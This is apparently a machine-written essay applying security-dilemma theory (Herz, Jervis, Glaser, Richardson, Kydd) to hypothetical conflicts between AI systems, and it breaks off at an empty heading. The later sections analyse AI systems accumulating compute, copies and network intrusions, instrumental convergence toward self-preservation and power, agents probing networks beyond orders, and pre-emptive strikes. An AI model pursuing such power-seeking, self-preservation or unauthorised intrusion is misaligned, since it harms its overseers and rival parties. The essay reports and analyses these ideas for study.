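# The spiral model and misread intentions in security dilemmas between AI systems

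## The security dilemma and two explanations of escalation

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps that make one actor safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. The idea comes from the study of international relations, where the actors are states and the steps are building armies and fleets and forming alliances. Scholars have two main accounts of how this leads to war. In the spiral model, threats and arms frighten an actor that seeks only security, so each side's defence provokes the other's. In the deterrence model, war comes when an expansionist actor sees concessions or restraint as weakness. The two accounts lead to nearly opposite advice, and choosing between them requires judging what a rival would do if it had an advantage.

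AI systems may come to face the same judgement about one another. A large language model can now choose actions over many steps in a game, a simulation or the world, and other systems can watch it gain computing power, running copies and skill at breaking into networks. It is unclear how much of the theory applies to software as well as to governments, because some of it depends on the structure of the situation and some on the habits of human minds.

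### Anarchy, fear and innocence

The political scientist John Herz gave the security dilemma its name. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) starts from anarchy, which in this literature means only that no authority stands above the groups in question. Groups in that position worry about being attacked, dominated or annihilated by their neighbours, so they gather power to escape the power of the others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry. The cycle has no natural stopping point because no group can ever feel entirely safe. The argument does not assume that any group makes a mistake or that any group is harmless.

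The historian Herbert Butterfield, writing in the same year, put much more emphasis on the harmlessness of both sides. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) he traced war to misunderstanding between states that both lean towards peace and are not especially wicked. Fear also drives conflict in his account, but mainly because a frightened government cannot see that its neighbour's intentions are peaceable, and seldom tries to imagine how its own conduct looks from across the border. Butterfield thought that a later historian could see both sides at once, which the belligerents could not.

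Robert Jervis, the political scientist who did most to turn the security dilemma into a theory, defined it by the effects of actions. The dilemma exists when many of the means by which a state pursues its own security "decrease the security of others", as Charles Glaser quotes him in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997). This definition still assumes anarchy but does not require states to have innocent intentions. Even so, the case that most needs explaining is when states with basically compatible goals end up competing and fighting.

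The differences between these accounts matter when one party may be an aggressor. Butterfield would regard such a case as a planned crime rather than a tragedy, while Herz holds that the competition for power continues whether or not the parties are innocent. Jervis's version is the easiest to apply to AI systems, because an observer can assess whether one system's gain makes another less safe without first determining either system's intentions.

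### What each model assumes about the adversary

Jervis compared the two models in the third chapter of his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. His 1988 article *War and Misperception* labelled them by the wars that inspired them. It called the spiral model the "World War I" model and used "World War II" for the model behind much of deterrence theory.

MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* describes how a spiral develops. One side threatens or punishes the other and expects better behaviour. The other side, angry or frightened, widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The first side concludes that its threat or punishment was too mild and applies a stronger one. Two countries with only a minor quarrel can end up at war this way. In this model, the adversary is a security seeker, an actor that would not attack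 if it felt safe, and the first side is wrong to expect threats to calm it.

The deterrence model starts from an expansionist, an actor that would use an advantage to take from others even if it felt safe. One side makes a concession, again expecting better behaviour. The expansionist believes that its threats won the concession, so it makes more threats and demands. Eventually the conceding side changes course and issues a warning it intends to act on. The expansionist has heard its warnings before, so it dismisses this one, goes too far and ends up at war. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that this model requires two misperceptions, while the spiral requires only one: the conceder misjudges the effect of concessions, and the expansionist then misjudges the conceder's resolve.

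Crossing the type of adversary with the type of policy gives four outcomes.

| | Firm policy (threats, arms, refusal) | Conciliatory policy (concessions, restraint) |
|---|---|---|
| **The adversary is a security seeker** | Harmful: it sees a menace, arms in reply and hardens its position | Right: its fear falls and the two sides can settle what divides them |
| **The adversary is an expansionist** | Right: it sees that an attack would meet resistance and holds back | Harmful: it sees weakness, asks for more and discounts later warnings |

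Someone who accepts the whole table can still favour either column. According to Jervis, hawks and doves disagree more about what a particular state wants than about how conflict works.

Suppose that the right policy does no harm against either kind of adversary. Let *p* be the probability that the adversary is a security seeker, *S* the harm from setting off a needless spiral, and *E* the harm from emboldening an expansionist. Firmness then has an expected harm of *pS*, and conciliation an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*E*. Conciliation has the lower expected harm only if *p* is greater than *E*/(*S* + *E*). If emboldening an expansionist would be three times as harmful as a spiral, a government should be more than 75 per cent sure that its rival is a security seeker before it conciliates. Two advisers who agree on *p* can therefore still recommend different policies because they weigh the two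 harms differently.

The table is too neat in some respects. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, sometimes either policy works and sometimes neither does, and several conditions change the odds within a row. Concessions to a strong state are riskier than concessions to a weak one, because the strong state will more readily credit its own threats for winning them. Giving way to a claim that both sides regard as legitimate implies less about one's general weakness. It also matters whether the thing conceded is cumulative, meaning that it adds to the recipient's power to take more. A state that gains a province with arms factories can revise its aims upwards because it can now seize more than before.

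Another condition is whether an aggressor knows it is one. If it does, it will assume that everyone else knows too, and will read any concession as fear. But some aggressors don't see themselves that way, and with them conciliation may be safer than firmness. The handout's example is Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II, which, according to the handout, forgot each act of aggression as soon as it had committed it. This example is awkward because the same Germany is usually used to illustrate a frightened state caught in a spiral.

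### The two standard cases

The 1930s seem at first to fit the deterrence model closely, because both of the misperceptions it predicts occurred in the expected order. At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France accepted Hitler's claim to the Sudetenland, the German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. In March 1939 he occupied Prague. Britain then promised to defend Poland, but according to Jervis, Hitler doubted that summer whether Britain would fight.

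Jervis argues that war would have come even if everyone had read everyone else correctly, because each side preferred fighting to the concessions that peace required. The case therefore does not support the claim that firmness would have kept the peace. The appeasers misread Hitler completely, but their critics were also wrong, because they did not see that only a war could stop him. If Britain and France had understood him, they would have fought earlier and on better terms. Deterrence could have worked on almost no account of Hitler except A. J. P. Taylor's, which portrays him as an opportunist led astray by Western acquiescence. The lesson of Munich is therefore narrower than its popular version. Against an adversary of this kind, concessions make a war harder to win, and firmness may only make it start sooner.

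Anglo-German relations before 1914 are the standard case for the spiral model, but a disputed one. Germany, already the strongest land power on the continent, built a battle fleet. Britain outbuilt it and drew closer to France and Russia, and many Germans saw the resulting Triple Entente as encirclement. On the spiral reading, each government was trying to protect what it had and mistook the other's precautions for preparations to attack. British officials disagreed about German intentions at the time. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote a famous memorandum on the question, and Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal. Some eighty years later, Jervis still thought it uncertain whether British policy had rested on the right answer.

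Jervis also doubted that the misreadings of July 1914 were decisive. Germany had hoped that Britain would stay neutral, but would probably have gone to war even if it had known it would have to fight the whole Entente. Britain's long-standing judgement of Germany mattered more, but it may not have been mistaken. Even a Germany with no wish to dominate was powerful, restless and paranoid enough to be a menace, and Britain could not safely let it win another European war, whatever its aims. The error Jervis was most willing to call a cause was the universal expectation of a short war, which had little to do with intentions. He thought the kaiser, the emperor and the czar would have preferred concessions if they had foreseen four years of slaughter.

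The German historian Fritz Fischer made the best-known case that Germany was not a security seeker, and the political scientist Keir Lieber renewed the challenge to the spiral reading in 2007. An essay in The New York Review of Books summarises Fischer as claiming that Germany had "more dynamic ambitions" than the other powers. The essay replies that Germany could have hoped to achieve those ambitions without war, and that they look exceptional only to a historian who confines himself to the German archives. On this view, all the powers were to some degree seeking gains, and each entered the crisis expecting another to back down. Butterfield defended Germany more strongly. According to the Mises Institute, a libertarian research body with its own reasons to favour his case for limited war, he rejected the idea that Germany was grasping for world power and stressed that it justifiably feared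 Russia's growth.

These positions are less opposed than they sound. Glaser (1992) argues in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* that the spiral model is not refuted by proof that Germany wanted to expand, or even that it provoked the war on purpose. A refutation would have to show that Germany wanted war for some reason other than insecurity, and historians still have much work to do to apply that test. German leaders believed that time was against them and that a quick victory would soon be out of reach. A state may deliberately plan a war for that reason and still be acting from fear. Evidence on German war plans can settle whether the war was inadvertent, which is a different question from whether insecurity motivated it.

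### When rising hostility is not a spiral

Escalation alone does not show that the spiral model applies. The United States and Japan exchanged threats as their relations worsened throughout the 1930s and until 1941, when the American oil embargo was followed four months later by the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jervis rejects a spiral as the explanation for the war because the exchange mostly revealed a conflict that already existed. Japan was willing to risk defeat rather than give up its dominance of China, and the United States was willing to fight rather than accept that dominance.

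Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War. Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the war and that France and Britain inflated a trivial dispute while trying to resolve it. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the beginning, and that the first moves were small only because each side expected an easy win. Both accounts have the same sequence of events, so choosing between them would require knowing what the two governments would have accepted at the outset.

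A contest can also raise its own stakes. Once a state has committed prestige and money to an issue, it loses more by retreating than it would have at the start, and Jervis observes that this can escalate a conflict without any misperception. American intelligence analysts saw this problem in Korea in 1953. They judged that China and the Soviet Union would probably accept an armistice if they faced a clear choice between that and heavy military losses. But they expected that the choice would be very hard to present clearly before military action began, and harder to make afterwards because communist prestige would then be at stake.

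Scholars do not even agree that a spiral must involve an error. Van Evera, in *Three Types of Spirals*, complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and separates three processes with different causes:

- A state knows that its defences will threaten others and provoke them, and sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls this a tragedy, and nobody in it has misperceived anything.
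- A state threatens others on purpose because it wrongly believes that threats make them comply. His examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II and the American air force general Curtis LeMay.
- A state injures another's interests without realising it, as the United States did in 1950 when its troops approached the Yalu river and it failed to see that China considered their distance from the border vital.

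Van Evera would reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds and call the tragic kind "security dilemma" conflicts. Glaser's reading of Jervis in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* supports a broader usage, in which the security dilemma is the rational foundation of the spiral model. The broader usage is better for AI systems because it leaves open whether a machine that reasoned flawlessly about its rivals would escape the spiral, which a definition should not decide in advance. The one merit of the narrower usage is that it requires the analyst to say where the error is. People tend to attribute a rival's conduct to its character when its situation explains the conduct equally well, but the tragic kind of spiral would occur even without this error.

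### Adversaries that are both afraid and greedy

Glaser argues that adversaries differ in two features, while the table above sorts them by only one. The first is whether a state is greedy, his word for wanting to expand for reasons other than security, and the second is whether it is insecure. In the spiral model the adversary is insecure but not greedy, and in the deterrence model it is greedy but secure. Neither model covers a state that is both greedy and insecure, which he considers the most important omission. He adds that each feature is a matter of degree.

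His vocabulary also avoids a problem with the common term "status quo power", which suggests that a peaceful state will leave things as they are. A state that is content with its borders may still start a war if it thinks it cannot otherwise keep them safe, so its neighbours may need to deter it. Likewise, a security seeker as defined here would not attack *if it felt safe*, but it might if it did not. According to Glaser, as states become more insecure, they are less willing to compromise, choose more confrontational tactics in a crisis, and have more reason to fight now rather than later.

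Neither column of the table suits a state that is both insecure and greedy, because firmness alone would make it more afraid and conciliation alone would encourage its greed. Glaser observes that the sensible response to such a state can be the same as the response to an adversary of unknown type. Jervis describes a policy that combines a credible willingness to fight with a credible willingness to consider the other side's interests, and that will not fail disastrously if its assumptions are wrong. He concedes that neither governments nor academics have worked out how to do this. Part of the difficulty is physical. A state can be firm without frightening others when defence is easier than attack and looks different from it, but this is harder when attack has the advantage.

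The label "deterrence model" leads readers to confuse the model with deterrence theory as a whole. Glaser explains why the model is much narrower. It assumes that the adversary is highly expansionist, shares few interests with the defender, knows the defender is peaceful, reads concessions as weakness, and treats a retreat on any issue as evidence of the defender's resolve on every other. The general theory leaves these questions largely open. Someone can reject all five assumptions and still believe that a credible threat of retaliation prevents attacks, so criticism of the model does not show that deterrence fails.

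### What "conflict between AI systems" can mean

The theory applies only when an actor with something to lose must infer a rival's intentions and no authority can reliably protect either of them. Three different arrangements are called conflict between AI systems, and they meet these conditions to different degrees. In all three, "intention" has to mean a disposition, or what the system would do with an advantage, and does not imply conscious purpose.

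In a simulation, a researcher tells a language model that it governs a country, describes the country's rivals and lets the model choose moves. The model loses nothing if its country loses. The fear, security and anarchy exist only in the scenario, and the experiment measures how the model interprets a rival's move and which reply it selects. The results are informative about a model that advises a real government, but less informative about how the same model would behave if another system could switch it off.

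When agents act for rival owners, the stakes are real but belong to the owners. Two companies or two armies might each run an agent that defends its network. Each side then has to judge both what the other owner ordered and what the other agent is disposed to do, and these can differ. An agent may probe a network that its owner never told it to touch, and the rival will see only the probe. The degree of anarchy also varies, because two companies in one country share courts and a police force, while two opposing armies do not.

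Systems that pursue their own goals would be closest to what Herz described. Losing its computing power, its running copies or its ability to act would end such a system's chances of reaching its goal, so it would have an interest in security that didn't come from an owner or researcher. Whether it would be a security seeker or an expansionist depends on the goal. A system that needs only a fixed amount of computing power could in principle be satisfied, but one whose goal always benefits from more would count as an expansionist even if it were safe. On Glaser's account, that expansionist could also be insecure.

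Most of the evidence so far comes from simulations. Their advantage over the archives of 1914 is that the researcher writes the rival's character and can know whether it is a security seeker. Jervis warns that for real states this may be impossible to establish even afterwards with every record open. Applying a result to agents with real owners, or to systems with goals of their own, requires a further argument that a model would act on the disposition it displays in a role when the stakes are real.

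## When one system's protection threatens another

Part of the security dilemma exists before either side forms an opinion of the other. It depends on how much each side stands to lose, whether attack is easier than defence, and how strongly each side reacts to the other's strength. This part of the theory is the most likely to apply to software because it doesn't require a mind that can be frightened or biased. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, worked out most of it using two games and two variables.

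### Two games and the cost of misplaced trust

In the stag hunt, a story that Jervis takes from Rousseau, hunters can trap a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Every hunter would rather have the stag than a rabbit, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. In the international version, cooperating means staying disarmed and defecting means arming.

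| Outcome for one player | Rank in the stag hunt | Rank in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1st | 2nd |
| The player defects, the other cooperates | 2nd | 1st |
| Both defect | 3rd | 3rd |
| The player cooperates, the other defects | 4th | 4th |

Two security seekers are roughly in a stag hunt, because neither wants an advantage for its own sake. An expansionist has the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma. But hunters who all prefer stag can still chase rabbits, because one may misunderstand the situation, lose control at the sight of a rabbit, or doubt a third hunter. If he voices that doubt, the others become more likely to leave.

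How much trust a hunter needs depends on how bad the worst outcome is. Suppose the four outcomes in the stag hunt are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to him. He should stay at his post if he thinks the other hunter is more than 50 per cent likely to stay. Now suppose he will starve if he eats nothing today, which lowers the worst outcome from 1 to −7. He then needs to be more than 90 per cent sure, even though he likes venison as much as before and thinks no worse of his companion.

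Jervis considers this fear of being exploited the strongest driver of the dilemma. A state that can survive being cheated or surprised can wait to see what its rival does rather than guess. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could ignore small disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, felt it had to interfere in its neighbours' politics. An AI system running in a single data centre that a rival could disable would be in Austria's position, while one that could recover from such a loss would be closer to Britain's.

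In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who expects to meet the same partner indefinitely has a reason to cooperate. That reason is weaker if one successful attack could eliminate the partner.

### Attack, defence and four possible worlds

The offence-defence balance covers two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. This mostly affects arms races, because if defence is cheaper, each reply can be smaller than the move that provoked it, and the competition dies down. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better by striking or waiting. This matters most in a crisis, because if striking first wins, even a state that wants peace has a reason to attack before its rival does.

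Jervis's second variable is whether states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognise one another, get warning when a neighbour starts to buy offensive weapons, and agree to ban those weapons. Delegates to the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much of their time on this distinction. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought it hopeless, because whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary John Simon replied that practical people could still place many weapons clearly on one side or the other, even without a sharp line. A fort can't move, so it can't occupy a neighbour's land. Heavy mobile guns are most useful to an army that needs to break through forts, and weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always for attack.

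| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. | A dilemma remains, but both sides may be able to feel safe. Most periods of history are closest to this. |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible. A buildup for attack gives warning. | Doubly safe. Security seekers have no reason to buy offensive forces. |

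European leaders before 1914 believed that attack had a large advantage and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces, so they behaved as if they were in the most dangerous of these worlds. But trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage, and Jervis thinks the same powers could have been in the safest world if they had understood their own technology. A state or an AI system therefore acts on its estimate of the balance between attack and defence, which may be badly wrong.

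The left-hand column may also be less uniform than it looks. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and finds that they are worst off when attack has an intermediate advantage. Deterrence then requires heavy arming, and the wars that do occur are large. When attack has a high advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less costly. This result concerns total costs, so it is compatible with Jervis's claim that a high offensive advantage makes war more likely, and a short war could still delete an AI system.

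### When an arms race settles and when it runs away

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, wrote the standard equations for an arms race. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two sides:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Each side arms faster the more arms the other has (*k* and *l*), and slower the more it has itself, because of fatigue and expense (*a* and *b*). A constant grievance or contentment (*g* and *h*) also affects each side's rate of arming. Both sides' arms levels settle if the restraints outweigh the reactions (*ab* > *kl*). If *ab* < *kl*, the balance point is unstable and arms can grow without limit.

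When the two sides are identical, the equations reduce to d*x*/d*t* = (*k* − *a*)*x* + *g*, and if *k* is less than *a* the level settles at *g*/(*a* − *k*). The table shows what happens if both sides start with no arms and *a* and *g* equal 1.

| Strength of reaction, *k* | Level at time 2 | Level at time 20 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.6 | 10 |
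| 1.1 | 2.2 | 63.9 | None: it runs away |

The grievance is the same in every row, so a side can end up with ten times the arms merely because each side reacts to the other. A side with ten times the grievance and no reaction would also settle at 10, so an observer who saw only that level could not tell the two cases apart. A runaway race would also be hard to recognise early, because the last two rows are still close together at time 2.

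The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* point out that even two contented sides, with *g* and *h* both negative, can enter an arms race if their reactions are strong enough. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is really defensiveness. In his terms, they mistake a large *k* for a large *g*.

He tested the equations on the combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increases against total spending, they lay close to a straight line whose slope implied that *k* exceeded *a* by about 0.73 a year, but the plot had only four points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that budgets can also grow exponentially for purely internal reasons, such as the influence of an arms industry, or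 because both sides are responding to a third country. Surveys of later attempts find little evidence of stable equations of this type. Military spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit them from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

The equations are therefore more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a forecast. Richardson himself called them a description of what people would do "if they did not stop to think", a description that may fit some automated systems better than governments. The restraining term *a* could be weak for software because, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) observe in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, running more copies of a program is often cheap and can become exponentially cheaper as the cost of computing falls. Speed doesn't decide whether a race settles. If *k*, *a* and *g*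 are all a thousand times larger, the systems reach the same final levels in a thousandth of the time, which leaves people much less time to intervene.

What a system reacts to also matters. Richardson tried a version of his model in which each side responds to the gap between the two arsenals instead of the rival's total. That version always settles, and he considered it inadequate for nations because arms races do occur. Two identical sides settle at *g*/*a*, which may still be high if upkeep is cheap. Even so, an agent built to close a gap is less dangerous in this model than one that reacts to its rival's total.

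### Break-ins that are meant as protection

Computer networks are a difficult case for Jervis's second variable because attackers and defenders may both need to be inside someone else's system. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan explains why states break in early. A cyber weapon usually has to fit its target, so a state that wants to be able to disable a network must enter it long before any conflict, study it and adapt the weapon's code. The state may want this ability only as a deterrent or for a contingency that never comes.

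States also break into rivals' computers to defend themselves. An operator who can see a rival's plans and tools can block an attack that would otherwise succeed. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe one such operation, in which the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency, entered computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. It learned the operators' past victims, future targets and tools.

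A state that discovers an intruder can't easily tell which of these purposes the intruder has. Buchanan adds that even an intrusion meant only for defensive warning may be dangerous, because the same access can be enough to wipe the machines. The attacks that erased data at the oil company Aramco and at Sony needed no more access than a defensive intrusion does. So the victim has reason to worry even if it correctly judges the intruder's present aim.

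A defensive intrusion is a much worse problem than a fort on the border, which protects its owner without entering anyone's territory, because the intrusion is itself what the neighbour fears.

In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva imagine two states using AI agents for cyber operations. The offensive agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get it further into the target network. The defensive agent learns that active defence protects its network better than passive defence. Without human oversight and rules for managing escalation, each agent's improvement makes the other more aggressive, and the exchange could end in cyberattacks with real-world consequences.

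This hypothetical scenario differs from the spiral model in two ways. First, one agent has orders to attack from the start, so at least one owner is not innocent. Second, neither agent needs a belief about the other's intentions, because reward for successful moves is enough to drive both. The scenario most resembles Richardson's picture of reaction without reflection. To stop it, a state would have to change what the agents learn from, because correcting a mistaken belief would have no effect.

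### How the balance changes with investment

Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the offence-defence balance also depends on how much both sides invest, though people often treat it as a fixed property of an era's technology. Their main example is the search for zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's developers and users. An attacker acquires one by finding a flaw that the defender has missed.

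Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the attacker puts in *A* units of effort and the defender *D*, and each unit is expected to find one flaw. If neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect to hold *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* zero-days. With ten flaws and equal effort, one unit each gives the attacker 0.9 of a zero-day on average. Five units each give 2.5, the maximum. Eight units each give 1.6, and ten give zero because the defender has found every flaw.

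As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits at first and the defender benefits later. At low levels of investment the two sides search different places, so the attacker finds gaps, but at high levels the defender covers every place worth attacking. Ground invasions follow the same pattern in the model, because an army that can man only half a border leaves openings that a larger army would close. Missile defence probably doesn't follow this pattern, because interceptors sometimes miss, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits. A defender is also unlikely to be able to fill the sky with interceptors without them getting in one another's way.

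The zero-day model makes strong assumptions. It adds no new flaws over time, although real software changes constantly, and it treats the two sides' discoveries as independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defence does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which could happen when rivals search with similar AI models. The formula also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows of it, but a defender that is slow to repair its systems remains exposed. For these reasons, Garfinkel and Dafoe regard the short-term effect of automated discovery as ambiguous. They are more confident about the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

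### Five kinds of AI buildup

A buildup here means an observable gain in a system's capabilities. Based on Jervis's variables, we can ask whether each kind of buildup favours attack and whether an observer could tell what it is for. The answers below are inferences from his criteria and from Garfinkel and Dafoe's models, not measurements.

Computing power by itself favours neither attack nor defence. The same chips can search a rival's network for flaws, repair one's own network or do something unrelated to security. Railways in the early twentieth century were similar, since they could carry goods or troops. Jervis notes that states found new transport links with no commercial value more alarming than others. Likewise, a rival might estimate a data centre's size but learn little about its purpose unless its capacity clearly exceeded any civilian use.

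If extra copies of a system run on separate machines, a rival can't destroy the system with one strike, so it can risk waiting in a crisis. Missile submarines gave the nuclear powers similar protection. But copies that can act can also attack, and Garfinkel and Dafoe expect larger swarms of drones to help attackers at first. A stored backup that isn't running is the least threatening kind of copy, but it reassures a rival only as long as starting it would take time and be visible.

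Hardened security is the clearest case of defence. Stronger access controls, like concrete around a missile silo, make a first strike against their owner harder without helping the owner launch one. They can still worry rivals, because a system that nobody can punish has less to lose from attacking. Jervis observes that criminals as well as policemen can use bulletproof vests, and that Hitler also built a line of forts. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of central Europe to reconsider their policies once fortifications stopped France from entering Germany.

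Vulnerability research is harder to interpret, because a flaw is equally useful for a repair and for an attack. The closest precedent is research on hunting submarines. A state that wanted to leave its rival's missile submarines alone could in principle give up this research, but then it wouldn't know how safe its own submarines were. Similarly, a system that never looks for ways to break in can't know how well its own defences would hold. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the research favours attack while both sides know little, and defence once the defender has found most of the flaws. An observer would learn more from what a system does with the flaws it finds than from the research itself, since a system that intends only to protect itself has less reason to keep a flaw in shared software secret.

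Resources such as electricity, chips and money support both attack and defence. If supply is limited, acquiring them can harm a rival without any attack, because the rival can't have whatever the other system secures. States without enough resources at home often try to control the sources abroad, which Jervis says partly explains Japan's expansion into China and Southeast Asia. The motive would disappear if some authority could guarantee supply. Such expansion also tends to create new things to protect. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years he found another region that Britain had to guard because it protected the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept moving further from India.

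Except for hardening and perhaps idle backups, these buildups look much the same whether their owner plans to attack or defend. Most of them therefore fall in the two worlds where the dilemma operates. Which of the two applies may depend on how much the rivals have already invested. Inspectors might be able to tell some offensive uses from defensive ones if they could see what the chips and copies are doing as well as how many there are.

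### Why different goals can produce the same buildup

The instrumental convergence thesis, that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, gives a more general reason to expect buildups to reveal little about intentions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces the idea to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and its examples include self-preservation, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to dominate its neighbours would both do better with more computing power.

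Alexander Turner's thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes Bostrom's argument that certain things raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that a broad spectrum of intelligent agents is therefore likely to pursue them. Turner defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), he and his co-authors proved that in a wide class of environments, optimal policies for randomly chosen rewards tend to move towards states with high power.

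In a toy case, a system must choose between two doors. One leads to a single outcome, and the other leads to a room from which the system can reach any of three others. If the values of the four outcomes are random and independent, the best outcome is behind the second door three times out of four. The door that keeps more options open is therefore better for most goals, even though none of them includes keeping options open for its own sake.

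Critics mainly dispute the inference that agents will pursue a goal because it is useful. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that a goal's usefulness doesn't show that agents will pursue it at all, let alone without limit. Most people want some money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. An argument that AI systems will seize power must show that they would go to that last extreme, and instrumental convergence alone doesn't show this. Turner's theorem doesn't either, because developers don't choose an AI system's goals at random and a trained system may not behave optimally.

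*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the thesis that they will, but doubts how much it can predict, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing its goals. Other agents' reactions also make prediction harder. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions that an agent may do better by changing its own goals than by preserving them, if the change makes it always honour contracts.

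The dispute affects what a rival can infer from a buildup. If very different goals lead to the same accumulation of chips and copies, the accumulation is weak evidence of any particular goal. If the critics are right that most goals call for only modest resources, a modest buildup is still weak evidence, but a very large one should cause more suspicion. A rival that doubts AI systems will generally seek power therefore has more reason to be alarmed by one that does.

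Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Such a system's rivals would face the greatest danger but could learn the least about its intentions from its growth, since a peaceful system in the same position might also gather power.

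## How suspicion grows without faulty reasoning

Game theorists have built several models in which two actors want peace, make no mistakes, and still arm against each other or fight. The models describe ideal reasoners rather than human beings, so they apply to any software whose situation fits their assumptions, some of which are demanding. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) quotes Jervis as suspecting that spirals happen partly because the actors in them do not understand them. If he was right, an AI system that reasoned perfectly about its rivals would have much less to worry about than these models suggest.

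### Fear of the other side's fear

Suppose two AI systems can each disable the other, and each must decide whether to hold or strike without knowing the other's choice. Both are security seekers with the following payoffs.

| | The other holds | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 4 | 0 |
| **Strike** | 3 | 2 |

These are the payoffs of a stag hunt. Let *q* be the probability that the other system will hold. Holding is worth 4*q* on average, and striking is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, so holding is at least as good when *q* is 2/3 or more. A system with less confidence than that should pre-empt, meaning attack first because it expects an attack, even though it would much rather have peace.

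The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that such doubts can reinforce themselves, a process he called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". One side might attack because it expects to be attacked. The other side knows this and so has more reason to attack, which gives the first side more reason too, and so on. In Schelling's formal version, which Baliga and Sjöström summarise, the original doubt comes from an imperfect warning system that may lead either side to attack by mistake.

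This process may not start between rational opponents. Fearon (1995) notes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that the political scientist Robert Powell denied that it would. With the payoffs above, a one-in-ten chance that the other system strikes because of a false alarm lowers *q* to 0.9, which is still well above 2/3. Each system can work out that the other will hold unless its alarm goes off, so the fear doesn't grow. For it to grow, they must also be unsure about something else, and later models differ mainly in what that is.

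### What a buildup reveals

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Kydd (1997) models two states that are each unsure of the other's motives and fears. Each state is randomly either greedy or a security seeker. Each then receives private intelligence about the other, which is right more often than wrong and leaves the recipient either trusting or fearful. The states can build arms in the first of two rounds and can attack in either. Kydd also assumes that attacking first brings an advantage, because otherwise two security seekers would be in no danger of war.

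In the equilibrium that represents a spiral, a trusting security seeker reveals its type by not building arms. A fearful security seeker builds them, so it looks like a greedy state. An observer who sees a buildup can rule out a trusting security seeker, so it correctly concludes, without any bias, that the rival is more likely to be greedy. In another equilibrium, even fearful security seekers refrain from building to show that they are harmless. This is most likely for weak states and for states that would find an arms race or a war very expensive.

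Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), is more optimistic. In it, states can differ in how much they want to change the status quo, and the trust between them can vary. *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) credits Kydd with showing that rational states can use costly gestures to reduce even very high distrust to a manageable level.

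In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) give a compact version of the 1997 model in which the spiral can end in war. Each side decides whether to mobilise, sees what the other has done, and then decides whether to attack, which only a mobilised side can do. Attacking has a private cost that varies between sides, and a few sides have such low costs that they always attack. If these committed attackers are rare enough, the security seekers with the highest costs do not mobilise. They accept a small risk of disaster and live in peace with any other security seeker. Security seekers with lower costs mobilise as a precaution. When two of these meet, each sees that the other has mobilised and both attack, although there would have been no war if either had stayed unmobilised.

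### Nine buildups in a row

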